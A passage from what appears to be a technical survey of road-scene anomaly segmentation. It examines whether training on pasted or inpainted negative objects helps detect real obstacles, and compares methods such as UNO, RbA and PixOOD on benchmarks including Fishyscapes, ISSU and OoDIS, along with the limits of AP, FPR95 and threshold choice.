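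The ImageNet-200 result is a reason for caution about road scenes. Its negatives came from 800 classes, a much broader set than COCO's, and evidently breadth alone doesn't guarantee better detection of everything outside the set. However, UNO trained with only one negative for every 255 inliers in a batch, which may partly explain its worse result.

### Which negatives matter on the road

Few studies of road scenes have varied the kinds of negatives used in training. Shoeb and colleagues note that methods use different datasets for outlier exposure and that little research examines how this choice affects detection. They add that the question matters more because current benchmarks cover few kinds of objects.

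Earlier work mostly compared whole datasets. In one study of whole-image classifiers, training on negatives did worse than average. Bevandić and colleagues objected that the study had averaged over every set of negatives, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, and recommended a very diverse set such as ImageNet instead. This is reasonable advice, but a diverse set is also more likely to contain the test objects. If greater diversity improves results, we therefore can't tell whether the network learned something general or just saw more of the kinds of objects it was tested on.

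*Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) found that diverse ImageNet negatives substantially improved outlier detection, but that the network had to train on pasted negatives to detect objects in front of an inlier background. Detection therefore depended both on the kinds of objects among the negatives and on how they were presented in training.

Overfitting to the negatives also depends on how long a network trains on them. Delić and colleagues report that their segmenter overfitted when they included negatives from the start of training, so they used negatives only in a short fine-tuning stage. This supports Shoeb and colleagues' concern about overfitting, but the best-performing version of UNO already includes this precaution.

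The best argument for pasted objects is that a broad range of negatives teaches a model to recognise objects on the road in general. The result on tree stumps and other obstacles fits this, as does RbA's gain of almost seven points on RoadAnomaly from only 300 COCO photographs, though those photographs could include several of the ten animals. UNO provides stronger evidence, because it did nearly as well on RoadAnomaly with pieces of ordinary street as its negatives.

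The defence also has limits. A likelihood ratio can miss anomalies that differ from inliers in a direction no negative covers, as in the one-dimensional example. A network that has learned a general notion of an object might not respond to spilled liquid or a hole in the road.

### A test with held-out categories

A direct test would remove the matching negatives and measure AP separately for each type of test object. For animals, it would compare three versions of the same segmenter:

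1. One fine-tuned on street scenes without negatives.
2. One fine-tuned on all the usual negatives.
3. One fine-tuned on the same negatives without any animals, including toy animals such as teddy bears.

All three should start from the same trained network and take the same number of fine-tuning steps. The second and third should also use the same number and sizes of pasted objects. The share of the gain that doesn't depend on matching negatives is then

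T = (AP_without − AP_none) / (AP_all − AP_none),

where AP_none, AP_all and AP_without are the results of the first, second and third versions on test animals. If they were 30, 90 and 80, for example, T would be 50/60, or 0.83, and most of the gain would come from something more general than having trained on animals. A value near zero would mean that the familiarity explanation is right.

The experiment needs another control, because removing animals also makes the negatives less varied. A fourth version should leave out a similar number of unrelated categories, such as kitchen items. If AP on animals fell just as much, the loss would come from reduced variety. Repeating the procedure for vehicles, furniture and other groups would show whether some negatives help with many kinds of test object and others with only their own kind.

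The evaluation for each type should treat all other anomalies as void and use the same inlier pixels. AP would still not be comparable between types, but T compares versions on the same pixels. Adding FPR95 would show whether detecting the hardest objects depends more on matching negatives than detecting average ones does.

The backbone would retain what it learned in pretraining. The test would measure what the negatives add to that knowledge, which is the disputed part of the lead.

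Fine-tuning ten versions at UNO's speed would take only about five hours on three GPUs. COCO's labels make it easy to remove a category, and both RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound-NoKnown have public test labels. Testing on RoadAnomaly21 would require help from its organisers, who hold the labels and have already scored animals, vehicles and other anomalies separately.

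## Whether models learn the look of a pasted object

Even if the negatives included no animals, a network could still learn another shortcut. Random pasting gives an object hard edges, the wrong light, an odd size and often an impossible position, such as a cow on a roof. In a mixed-content image these cues predict the label perfectly, because every pasted pixel is a negative and no other pixel is. A network could reach almost zero training loss on the negatives by learning that "pasted means anomaly", without learning anything about cows, but that rule would be useless on a real road.

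Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* that pasted objects often clash with the background in light, position and scale, and that a network may learn to detect the clash instead of the object.

### What pasting does to a network

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), the road inpainting paper, describes a network that learned the look of pasted objects. The method trains this comparison network on real roads overlaid with synthetic obstacles. The sharp edges of the overlays made the network too sensitive to fine texture, so it raised false alarms on roads rougher than those in Cityscapes. The remedy was to blur the training images and then add noise at two scales.

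Researchers still paste objects into scenes because training on whole foreign photographs can fail badly. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, trained an outlier head on whole street scenes and whole ImageNet photographs. It separated street scenes from whole foreign images almost perfectly, with an AP of 98.9. On animals pasted into street scenes, its AP was only 3.5, below the 5.0 of an ordinary segmenter. Training on pasted patches raised the AP on these animals to 34.9.

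The test animals were also pasted, so that gain could come from recognizing pasted objects. The Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set is a better test because its obstacles are real. On it, maximum softmax had an AP of 7.8. The outlier head reached 25.4 when every patch covered 5% of the image, and 36.9 when patch size varied randomly between 0.1% and 10%. The patches were rectangles that included some of their original background, so their outlines looked nothing like a box on a road. A network that had learned only to find such rectangles would have gained nothing on this set.

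Patch size did affect what the network learned. With patches of a fixed size, FPR95 on the same images was 90.0%, far worse than the 26.6% of maximum softmax. Varying the size lowered FPR95 to 20.0%. The network had therefore learned at least one unrealistic feature of pasted negatives, their uniform size, and this made detection worse on real roads.

### Fishyscapes Static and Lost and Found

Fishyscapes Static is the obvious benchmark to check for paste detection, because it was made in much the same way as mixed-content images. Its creators discard Pascal VOC objects that are very small or cut off by the edge of the source photograph, and can paste the rest anywhere except on the camera car.

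Blum and colleagues match the pasted objects to the street but skip the steps that need a 3D model, such as adapting shadows and lighting. They describe the blending in detail for the related Fishyscapes Web, where they soften the object's outline, shift its brightness towards that of the pixels it covers, and add colour noise. Later editions also match the colours to the street and add motion blur, position-dependent blur and glow. In Static they apply the synthetic fog to the inlier pixels, which could leave a pasted sheep looking unusually clear in a foggy street.

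Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their survey because a model could overfit to the synthetic nature of the objects and fail to generalise to real unknowns. Blum and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem, so they published only 30 validation images, with a small separate set of objects, to stop researchers from learning how the data was made. They also included Lost and Found partly to expose methods that detect image editing instead of anomalies.

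On the hidden test sets, the difference between pasted and real objects is large.

| Method | Trained on pasted objects | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 12.9 | 1.8 | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Embedding Density | No | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 72.3 | 43.9 | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.4 | 44.2 | 1.7% | 7.6% |
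| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2 | 46.0 | 0.8% | 4.4% |

(For PEBAL's FPR95 on Lost and Found, Xia and colleagues list 6.2%. That is identical to DenseHybrid's figure and probably a copying error.)

PEBAL and Mask2Anomaly lose about half of their AP on real objects. This is weaker support for the objection than it seems, because Embedding Density loses more than nine-tenths of its AP and was trained without negatives. Embedding Density may still respond to blending, as its drop on Fishyscapes Web suggested, but it can't have learned this from pasted training objects.

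Much of the gap exists because anomalies are rarer in Lost and Found, where they make up about 0.3% of the evaluated pixels, compared with about 2.4% in Static. A detector that catches 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 1% of inliers would have a precision of about 70% on Static and 22% on Lost and Found.

FPR95 removes the effect of how rare anomalies are, but some of the gap remains. On Lost and Found, PEBAL's false positive rate is about 4.5 times as high, Mask2Anomaly's more than five times, and Embedding Density's just under three times. The order reverses in percentage points, with increases of about 30 for Embedding Density, 6 for PEBAL and 4 for Mask2Anomaly. DenseHybrid was also trained on pasted objects, but its FPR95 hardly changes. So training on pasted objects doesn't always produce a large gap, and methods trained without them can have one too.

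Object size also matters. Bevandić and colleagues plotted their Lost and Found results against object area. Their outlier head did better on large objects, while maximum softmax did better on small ones because it responds mostly to edges. They attribute the head's weakness on small objects partly to the network's output resolution, which is a quarter of the image's in each direction.

Static also has more familiar streets and objects than Lost and Found, so a high score on Static could come from the familiar streets and objects or from the look of pasting. The score gap between the two sets doesn't show how much each contributes.

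### Gains on pasted and real objects

Comparing the same method with and without real negatives is more informative. If training taught a network only to recognise pasting, AP would rise on Static and stay the same on Lost and Found, where nothing is pasted.

| Method | Test set | AP, without real negatives | AP, with real negatives | Gain | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | Static | 76.0 | 93.6 | 17.6 | 73% |
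| EAM | Lost and Found | 9.4 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 60% |
| UNO | Static | 91.1 | 95.8 | 4.7 | 53% |
| UNO | Lost and Found | 56.4 | 74.8 | 18.4 | 42% |

Both methods gain three to four times as many points on the real objects as on Static, so detecting pasted objects can't be the whole explanation. But the difference in points overstates the evidence for this, because scores on Static were already close to the maximum. The gains on Static are somewhat larger as a share of the points still available.

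EAM's FPR95 fits the objection better than its AP does. With negatives, EAM's FPR95 falls from 10.1% to 1.2% on Static but only from 41.5% to 39.2% on Lost and Found. So EAM learned to find even the hardest pasted objects but still misses some of the real ones. UNO's FPR95 falls more on Lost and Found, from 55.1% to 2.7%, than on Static, where it falls from 1.5% to 0.3%.

EAM's additional street scenes could explain part of its gain on real roads. UNO's comparison avoids this problem, but both of its versions trained on pasted content, so both could learn the look of pasting. The 18.4 points are what real objects add on top of any gain from learning that look.

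### Negatives cut from street scenes

On RoadAnomaly, UNO did nearly as well when trained with pasted pieces of ordinary street as negatives as it did with ADE20K objects. For example, a piece of wall pasted in the middle of the road is a negative, although the same wall is an inlier in its usual place. The full validation results also include Static and FPR95.

| Negatives | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static | FPR95, RoadAnomaly | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static |
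|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street pieces | 86.5 | 67.2 | 79.2 | 7.6% | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Generated patches | 82.4 | 74.5 | 96.9 | 9.2% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| ADE20K objects | 88.5 | 81.8 | 98.0 | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The street pieces contain no new categories, so the network can learn from them only that something doesn't fit its surroundings, perhaps because of an edge where none belongs, a jump in scale, or a texture in the wrong place. That is nearly enough on RoadAnomaly, so for large animals and rocks, most of UNO's benefit from its negatives seems to depend little on which objects researchers paste.

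What the network learned from pasted street pieces also works on RoadAnomaly's untouched photographs, where a real cow has no artificial edge. This result therefore supports the objection less than it first seems to, even though pasting is the only unusual thing about a street piece. The network may have learned to detect mismatches with the surroundings more generally, or training may have made it less confident about anything unusual.

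The results on Static are harder to reconcile with paste detection. Street pieces and Static objects are both pasted, so a network that detects pasted edges should do well on Static after training on street pieces. But UNO's AP with street pieces is almost 19 points lower than with ADE20K objects. It is also below the 87.3 that EAM scores on the same images without any negatives, using the same measure of inlier uncertainty. That comparison is approximate, because UNO adds a negative class and the two networks had different training. UNO could also have learned about edges without learning about wrong lighting, because street pieces match the light and colour of a street better than a Pascal sheep does.

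UNO's FPR95 on the small hazards of Lost and Found is 62.5% when the model is trained with street pieces and 1.3% with ADE20K objects. A small box on a road fits its surroundings fairly well, so detecting a mismatch may not be enough to find it.

### Painting objects into the scene

A more direct test is to make the negatives look realistic and see what changes. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, do this with a pipeline called POC:

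1. A segmentation model that accepts text descriptions finds a suitable area, usually "the road".
2. The program picks a region of random size and position inside that area.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaints the region from a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
4. The segmentation model outlines the new object, and the program discards the image if it can't find one.
5. The program blends the object into the original photograph with a soft edge, which keeps some of its shadow and reflections.

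This deals with most of the complaints about pasting. The generator matches the object's lighting to the scene, and tends to make a bird smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region. Choosing the position helps less than one might expect. Human judges preferred the chosen position in 43% of image pairs and a random one in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest.

De Jorge and colleagues then fine-tuned three existing methods, changing only the negatives. One version used pasted COCO objects, another used painted objects of the same classes, and a third used painted objects from 25 other classes that are likely to appear on a street. The table shows AP.

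| Method | Test set | Pasted COCO objects | Painted, same classes | Painted, street classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Lost and Found | 64.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| RPL | Lost and Found | 58.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| RbA | Lost and Found | 70.9 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| RPL | Static | 89.6 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| RbA | Static | 72.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | RoadAnomaly | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| RPL | RoadAnomaly | 59.2 | 64.2 | 69.4 |
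| RPL | RoadAnomaly21 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 78.2 |

On Lost and Found, painting the same classes instead of pasting them adds 8 to 11 points for all three methods. Pasting seems to hurt their performance on real objects. However, nearly all the painted objects are on the road, like the hazards in Lost and Found, so position could explain the gain equally well as realism. A version with COCO objects pasted only on the road would separate the effects of position and realism.

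The most surprising results are on Static, where training on painted objects instead of pasted ones raises AP by more than five points for both RPL and RbA. For Mask2Anomaly, the best F1 at any threshold stays about the same (82.7 with pasted objects and 82.0 with painted ones). If models trained on pasted objects did well on Static because they recognised pasting, training on painted objects should have lowered their scores. These results are the best evidence that high scores on Static don't depend on training with pasted edges.

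RPL drops by ten points on RoadAnomaly21, and its FPR95 rises from 18.1% to 46.8%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the images differ so much from Cityscapes that realistic negatives help only a little. Another possible reason is that anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 can be anywhere, while the painted negatives are mostly on the road. The result may also be noisy. The scores seem to come from only the ten public validation images, since RbA's results before fine-tuning don't match its test-set results.

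### Realism, variety and quantity

Xia and colleagues instead generate whole pictures of objects with Stable Diffusion, cut the objects out, and use a blending model to choose each object's position and adjust its size and lighting. Their training set has 25,051 generated objects and 19,449 from COCO.

In their test with RPL, replacing ordinary pasted objects with this set raised AP on the Lost and Found validation set from 66.7 to 71.0 and cut FPR95 from 3.7% to 1.7%. On RoadAnomaly, AP stayed at 67.7. They list 44,500 objects for both versions, but the figures for the pasted version largely match those they give for the published RPL, which used 46,751, so the counts may differ slightly, though not by enough to matter.

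This test changes two things at once, because the new objects are both more varied and better blended. With the full method, which adds a new loss and anomaly score, increasing the number of objects from 11,125 to 44,500 also raised AP, from 72.9 to 77.9 on Lost and Found and from 65.7 to 74.2 on RoadAnomaly. These gains were at least as large as those from replacing the pasted objects.

On the hidden Fishyscapes test sets, the full method raises AP from 55.4 to 71.4 on Lost and Found compared with RPL and its contrastive loss, but only from 96.0 to 96.5 on Static. Static is evidently now too easy to show an improvement that is large on real objects. The better negatives can't explain all of the 16-point gain on Lost and Found, since on the validation set they account for about four of the full method's 11-point gain over plain RPL.

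Image generators don't always produce good negatives. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) used one for object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. It replaced known objects with strange versions, using prompts such as one for an object that "defies the laws of physics". The resulting detector had an AUROC of 80.4 on unknown objects, compared with 83.7 for a plain energy score without outlier training. Two methods that generate outliers directly as feature vectors reached 89.0 and 89.7. Feature vectors have no edges or lighting, so those methods gained from synthetic outliers without paste artefacts. But a distorted dog is a different kind of negative from a cow in a realistic position, so the poor result is weak evidence about POC.

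### Pasting known objects as a control

Pasting known objects into test images is a simple way to catch a method that detects pasting rather than anomalies. From January 2020, the organisers of Fishyscapes Web added cars, people and other Cityscapes objects to some of the images and counted them as inliers, so a method that flags everything pasted would raise false alarms. They reported that an outlier head trained on pasted patches was still very robust on the changing set of objects. The control isn't perfect, because they didn't place the known objects randomly or match their colours. A network could still use an odd position to tell a pasted sofa from a pasted car.

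De Jorge and colleagues used the same control in their own test images, where the generator painted both known and unknown objects. On the version based on Cityscapes, fine-tuning on ordinary pasted COCO objects raised the AP of Mask2Anomaly from 35.4 to 93.9 and that of RPL from 13.8 to 88.4. These models had trained on cut-out objects with hard edges, but they couldn't have used such edges to find the test objects, which had none. They also couldn't have relied on traces of the image generator, because the known objects had those too.

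The same control would be easy to use in training. The fine-tuning recipes compared here insert only negatives, which is why the rule "pasted means anomaly" works so well during training. Pasting in cars and pedestrians from other street scenes, with their correct labels, would make the rule wrong for about half of the pasted objects. If AP on real obstacles then stayed the same, paste detection would have contributed little to it.

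## Whether the rankings hold on other roads and at a fixed threshold

The usual test sets differ in roads, cameras and objects all at once, so when a method does well on one set and badly on another, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues built a benchmark, ISSU, that separates some of these factors (*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, 2025). Their team includes developers of PixOOD, EAM and UNO, so it had advocates for both density scoring and mask transformers.

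### The ISSU benchmark

ISSU consists of Indian street scenes with labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes and for anomalies. Its 3,436 training images contain no anomalies. One test set has 980 static images from the same sources as the training images, and the other has 1,140 labelled frames from video clips that drivers recorded with a cheap dashcam. The anomalies are on the road or within two metres of it, and include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of stones and deep potholes. Cityscapes has no class for auto-rickshaws, but they are so common in India that ISSU labels them void rather than anomalous.

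Each method has two versions, one trained on the Indian images and one on Cityscapes. Comparing the two versions on the same test images shows how much worse a method performs in an unfamiliar place. Comparing the static images with the dashcam frames shows the effect of a worse camera, although the scenes and objects differ too. Laskar and colleagues score the road alone and then the whole scene. Each cell in the table gives AP and FPR95.

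| Scored area | Trained on | Test images | PixOOD | RbA without negatives | RbA with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | India | Static | 93.1 / 4.3% | 92.7 / 77.5% | 95.8 / 1.7% |
| Road | India | Dashcam | 83.1 / 10.1% | 53.4 / 98.9% | 57.2 / 33.7% |
| Road | Cityscapes | Static | 92.3 / 5.1% | 62.4 / 99.1% | 76.1 / 68.9% |
| Road | Cityscapes | Dashcam | 84.3 / 10.8% | 32.5 / 99.3% | 37.9 / 87.9% |
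| Whole scene | India | Static | 20.3 / 39.4% | 75.7 / 73.4% | 79.1 / 3.9% |
| Whole scene | India | Dashcam | 6.2 / 56.5% | 36.5 / 94.9% | 37.7 / 29.4% |
| Whole scene | Cityscapes | Static | 11.4 / 73.7% | 43.3 / 97.3% | 56.4 / 80.7% |
| Whole scene | Cityscapes | Dashcam | 4.8 / 80.7% | 15.7 / 98.5% | 24.6 / 91.6% |

On the road, the ranking depends on the training images. On the static images, RbA with negatives leads PixOOD by almost three points after training on images from India, but trails it by 16 after training on Cityscapes. PixOOD's AP changes by about one point when the training country changes, which Laskar and colleagues attribute to roads looking much the same everywhere. PixOOD also keeps its backbone frozen, so less of it can overfit to the German streets in Cityscapes.

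On the whole scene, RbA has a much higher AP than PixOOD in every setting. Laskar and colleagues say that PixOOD has no built-in representation of objects and flags scattered pixels with high confidence. The way the original PixOOD combines its 19 class scores may also contribute to its lower AP.

Negatives raise RbA's AP on the static images by about three points after training on Indian data, but by 13 to 14 after training on Cityscapes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if negatives helped only on familiar streets. But other mask transformers benefit less. With Indian training data and whole-scene scoring, adding negatives lowers EAM's AP from 77.1 to 76.8 and that of PEBAL on Mask2Former from 69.9 to 64.5.

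SAFe, the density method from 2026, is less sensitive to the change of country when measured by FPR95. Delić and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.7% on the static whole scenes after training in India and 16.9% after training on Cityscapes. Its AP still falls from 58.8 to 32.1, well below RbA's 56.4. SAFe also uses SAM3, a segmenter that accepts text prompts, to find the road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas its lowest anomaly score. Its information about Indian roadsides therefore doesn't come from Cityscapes alone. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, and SAM3 accounts for three-quarters of that time.

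### Light and object size

Of the 980 static images, 132 show night, dawn, rain or fog. The next table covers the whole scene after training in India.

| Method | AP, day | AP, low light | FPR95, day | FPR95, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 34.2 | 5.6 | 32.5% | 60.6% |
| RbA without negatives | 77.1 | 68.0 | 5.6% | 97.4% |
| RbA with negatives | 79.6 | 75.4 | 3.4% | 74.4% |

In bad light, RbA with negatives loses only four points of AP, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4%, so it must be missing some objects badly.

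The results by object size are object-level F1 scores for the same images and training set, taken from the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*.

| Object size | PixOOD | RbA without negatives | RbA with negatives | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 to 16×16 pixels | 22.4 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| Up to 48×48 | 43.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 51.1 |
| Up to 112×112 | 51.2 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 77.8 |
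| Larger | 20.3 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 68.3 |

PixOOD does better than RbA on small objects and far worse on very large ones, which it rarely covers completely. Training on negatives makes RbA slightly better on large objects and worse on small ones. UNO also trains on negatives and has the best results in the first three rows, so this pattern doesn't hold for outlier exposure in general. Small objects matter a lot for a car, because most obstacles look small when there is still plenty of time to brake.

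### How a few missed objects raise FPR95

RbA without negatives has an FPR95 of 5.6% by day and 97.4% in low light. Its FPR95 over all 980 images is 73.4%, although only about one in seven was taken in low light. EAM without negatives has almost the same FPR95 in each condition (5.1% and 95.6%), but its overall FPR95 is only 5.9%. This is probably because badly missed objects make up slightly more than 5% of all anomalous pixels for RbA and slightly less for EAM.

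A simple model shows why 5% matters so much. Suppose a detector finds most objects perfectly, but a share m of the anomalous pixels belongs to objects it doesn't notice, and these pixels score like ordinary inliers. If m is below 5%, the threshold never has to reach them. If m is larger, catching 95% of anomalous pixels means catching a fraction (m − 0.05)/m of the unnoticed ones. The same fraction of inliers then exceeds the threshold, so

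FPR95 = 1 − 0.05/m.

With m at 6%, FPR95 is 17%. At 10% it is 50%, and at 20% it is 75%.

Mask transformers can do worse than this model, because they can give a missed object a lower anomaly score than an ordinary inlier. EAM without negatives does this on RoadAnomaly21. Its AP is 76.3, but its FPR95 is 93.9%, so 5% of the anomalous pixels score lower than 93.9% of the inlier pixels. In a set of 100 images, 5% of the anomalous area equals the anomalous area in five average images. Even if every image had 2048 by 1024 pixels, two objects the size of the largest one would be enough to make up that 5%.

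The ISSU supplement plots this effect for RbA and UNO after training on Cityscapes and negatives. Both detect about 80% of anomalous pixels while flagging at most 15% of inliers. Lowering the threshold further adds only false alarms over a wide range before the missed objects are detected. The example images show whole objects that the networks missed.

FPR95 is therefore a poor measure of how well a method performs on the objects it does detect. On the static whole scenes after Cityscapes training, RbA with negatives has a worse FPR95 than PixOOD (80.7% compared with 73.7%). But when both are set to flag 5% of inliers, RbA catches 79.0% of anomalous pixels and PixOOD only 33.2%. Neither method is usable at the FPR95 threshold. Laskar and colleagues also measured segmentation accuracy on the known classes, counting the anomaly detector's errors. RbA's accuracy falls from 57.5 to 11.9 at the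 FPR95 threshold, because false alarms replace most of the correct labels, but only to 55.1 at 5% false positives.

### What AP can hide

AP has the opposite problem. A method can miss some objects completely and still rank near the top. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, Shoeb and colleagues list these results:

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 85.1 | 4.5% |
| LR | 83.7 | 100% |
| UEM | 81.0 | 1.5% |
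| RbA with negatives | 79.3 | 22.6% |

LR, the likelihood-ratio method built on the Segment Anything Model, ranks above UEM by AP. A detector that finds 84% of the anomalous pixels with no false alarms, and gives the other 16% its lowest score, has an AP of about 84 and an FPR95 of 100%. LR is quite close to this case. On average, 95.9% of the area of its predicted objects lies on true anomalies, the highest share in the comparison, but it can entirely miss objects that receive no prompt. UEM's masks include much more area outside the true anomalies, but UEM can catch 95% of anomalous pixels while flagging only 1.5% of the road.

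Even AP and FPR95 together can't always separate a harmless error from a dangerous one. One detector might mark 90% of every object and miss only the edges, while another marks nine objects out of ten completely and misses the tenth. If all objects are the same size and the missed pixels score equally low, the two detectors have the same AP and FPR95, although only the second would let a car drive into an object.

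### Separate objects and video

Scoring objects instead of pixels helps with this problem. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives every object in three of the usual test sets its own label, so a flock of sheep counts as dozens of objects instead of one region. This turned the 262 connected regions of RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects. In its object-level AP, a prediction counts as correct if it overlaps a true object by at least a set minimum, and the score is averaged over minimums from 50% to 95%.

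| Method | Negatives | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | No | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| UGainS | Yes | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 |
| SAFe | No | 32.6 | 17.7 | 41.7 |

SAFe now leads on all three sets without negatives, although the original 2024 results, in the first three rows, seemed to show that separating unknown objects requires them. In those results, U3HS, which groups pixels in uncertain regions by learned features, was a weak representative of methods without negatives. Its code wasn't available, so Nekrasov and colleagues rebuilt it with its developers. UGainS prompts a Segment Anything model at points where RbA's score is high, and SAFe takes its outlines from SAM3, so good outlines probably matter more here than the choice between density scoring and outlier exposure.

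The ranking of the two outlier-trained methods depends on object size. For objects smaller than 1,000 pixels, UGainS scores 8.5 and Mask2Anomaly scores 1.3. For objects larger than 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly leads 32.2 to 17.4.

On video, warnings also need to be steady from frame to frame, because a car can't easily use one that flickers. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, retrained several image methods and compared them with video models. They included no density method, so their results don't show which family is better, but they do show how well the ranking of mask transformers holds up. The table gives pixel-level AP and FPR95 on three of their four datasets.

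| Method | Lost and Found, Germany | SOS, Germany | LidarSOD, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 10.4 / 36.1% | 74.4 / 21.0% | 1.8 / 26.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 15.0 / 22.8% | 64.8 / 25.1% | 2.6 / 46.4% |
| EAM | 7.3 / 93.3% | 71.8 / 64.4% | 5.1 / 30.9% |
| RbA | 43.0 / 94.4% | 86.2 / 7.7% | 2.1 / 86.4% |
| CC-SAM2 (video) | 57.8 / 6.2% | 79.2 / 3.7% | 14.0 / 25.6% |

RbA has the highest AP of the image methods on both German datasets, but a lower AP than EAM and Mask2Anomaly in India. On Lost and Found, its FPR95 is far worse than that of plain maximum logit. All the methods produce many false alarms on the Indian roads, and more at night.

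CC-SAM2 adds a decoder for the known classes to SAM 2, a general-purpose video segmenter, and has the lowest FPR95 on all three datasets. SAM 2's pretraining could explain much of this lead. Rai and colleagues attribute the lead to the use of several frames, which is doubtful because increasing the input from two frames to eight in their own test cut CC-SAM2's AP on SOS from 65.3 to 16.9. They suggest that the frames, at about three per second, were too far apart to help.

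They also measured how consistently a method labels the same pixels correctly across consecutive frames. On SOS, maximum logit scores 60.2 on this measure and RbA scores 44.7, although RbA's AP is 12 points higher.

### The road area and the small-object filter

RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown evaluate predictions only on the road. Shoeb and colleagues point out that this turns the task into separating foreground from background. A car would need another network to find the road, and the benchmarks don't count that network's errors.

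*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* reports that a small version of PixOOD has an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8% on the road in Lost and Found. When everything off the road is counted as inlier, its AP falls to 0.2 and its FPR95 rises to 70.5%.

That probably exaggerates the problem. Lost and Found has no detailed background labels, so every ambiguous or unfamiliar thing beside the road counts as an inlier in this test. On the Fishyscapes version, which has such labels, Delić and colleagues list PixOOD with an AP of 40.6 and an FPR95 of 8.9%, still much worse than its results on the road.

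Adding SAM3 to average the scores within each segment and suppress known background raises PixOOD's AP there to 73.1 and lowers its FPR95 to 5.2%. The same steps raise SAFe's AP from 60.4 to 81.3, but they also raise its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Most likely, SAM3 included a few obstacles in the road or another background region, which gave them the lowest possible score. Delić and colleagues describe the higher FPR95 as a trade-off that the gain in AP offsets. It could be a bad trade-off for a car, because the filter that removes false alarms also hides some real obstacles.

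The object-level scores on RoadObstacle21 have a similar limitation, because the software deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that detecting small objects is one of the main reasons to use segmentation. The rule also favours noisy methods, since a detector could raise a hundred 40-pixel false alarms in every image without lowering its object-level score. ISSU leaves out anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, so it doesn't test the most distant objects either.

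### A threshold fixed in advance

A car's anomaly threshold has to be set before the car meets an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues warn that tuning the threshold on the test labels, as SegmentMeIfYouCan does for its object-level scores, hides the fact that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, so a small error in the setting would ruin their results.

AP and FPR95 can't reveal this either, because they depend only on how a test set's pixels rank, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither. Suppose inlier scores follow a Gaussian and the threshold flags 1% of them in the training city. If all scores rise by one standard deviation in another city, the same threshold flags 9% of inliers there, and if they rise by two, it flags 37%.

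PixOOD addresses the choice of a fixed threshold most explicitly, because it calibrates its score on the inlier training data. This calibration holds only if new streets produce the same features as the training streets. Scores from outlier-trained segmenters have no built-in calibration, but an engineer could similarly choose a threshold for them on known streets.

None of these benchmarks fixes a threshold on one set of roads and reports the false alarms on another. Even ISSU's figures at 5% false positives depend on a threshold set using the test labels. SAFe's results on OoDIS come closest, because Delić and colleagues chose the threshold that separates anomalies from inliers on validation images and applied it to hidden test images. But choosing it required labelled anomalies, and the object-level AP doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

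The indirect evidence doesn't clearly favour either family. On the road, PixOOD's FPR95 on static images hardly differs between Indian and Cityscapes training, while RbA with negatives rises from 1.7% to 68.9%. This suggests that PixOOD's scores for road are more stable, but the threshold could still shift even if the ranking is stable. On the whole scene, the share of anomalous pixels detected at 5% false positives falls from 50.9% to 33.2% for PixOOD and from 95.9% to 79.0% for RbA.

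Earlier work also found that training on negatives doesn't make a detector reliable in unfamiliar scenes. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) reports that energy was more robust than maximum logit on RoadAnomaly, but that simple processing of the logits couldn't remove the false alarms caused by domain shift. *ATTA* (2023) describes older detectors that flagged changes in road surface, light and camera position as anomalies. It reduces these errors by adapting the network to each new scene at test time. Shoeb and colleagues report that this nearly doubles the running time.

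A proper test would be easy to run on ISSU. It would set each method's threshold to flag 1% of inliers on Cityscapes validation images, then measure false alarms and missed objects in India at that same threshold. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) uses two other datasets that would suit this test because they combine changed conditions with labels for both known classes and anomalies. One has 200 images of night and bad weather with artificially painted objects.

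### Outlier exposure and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

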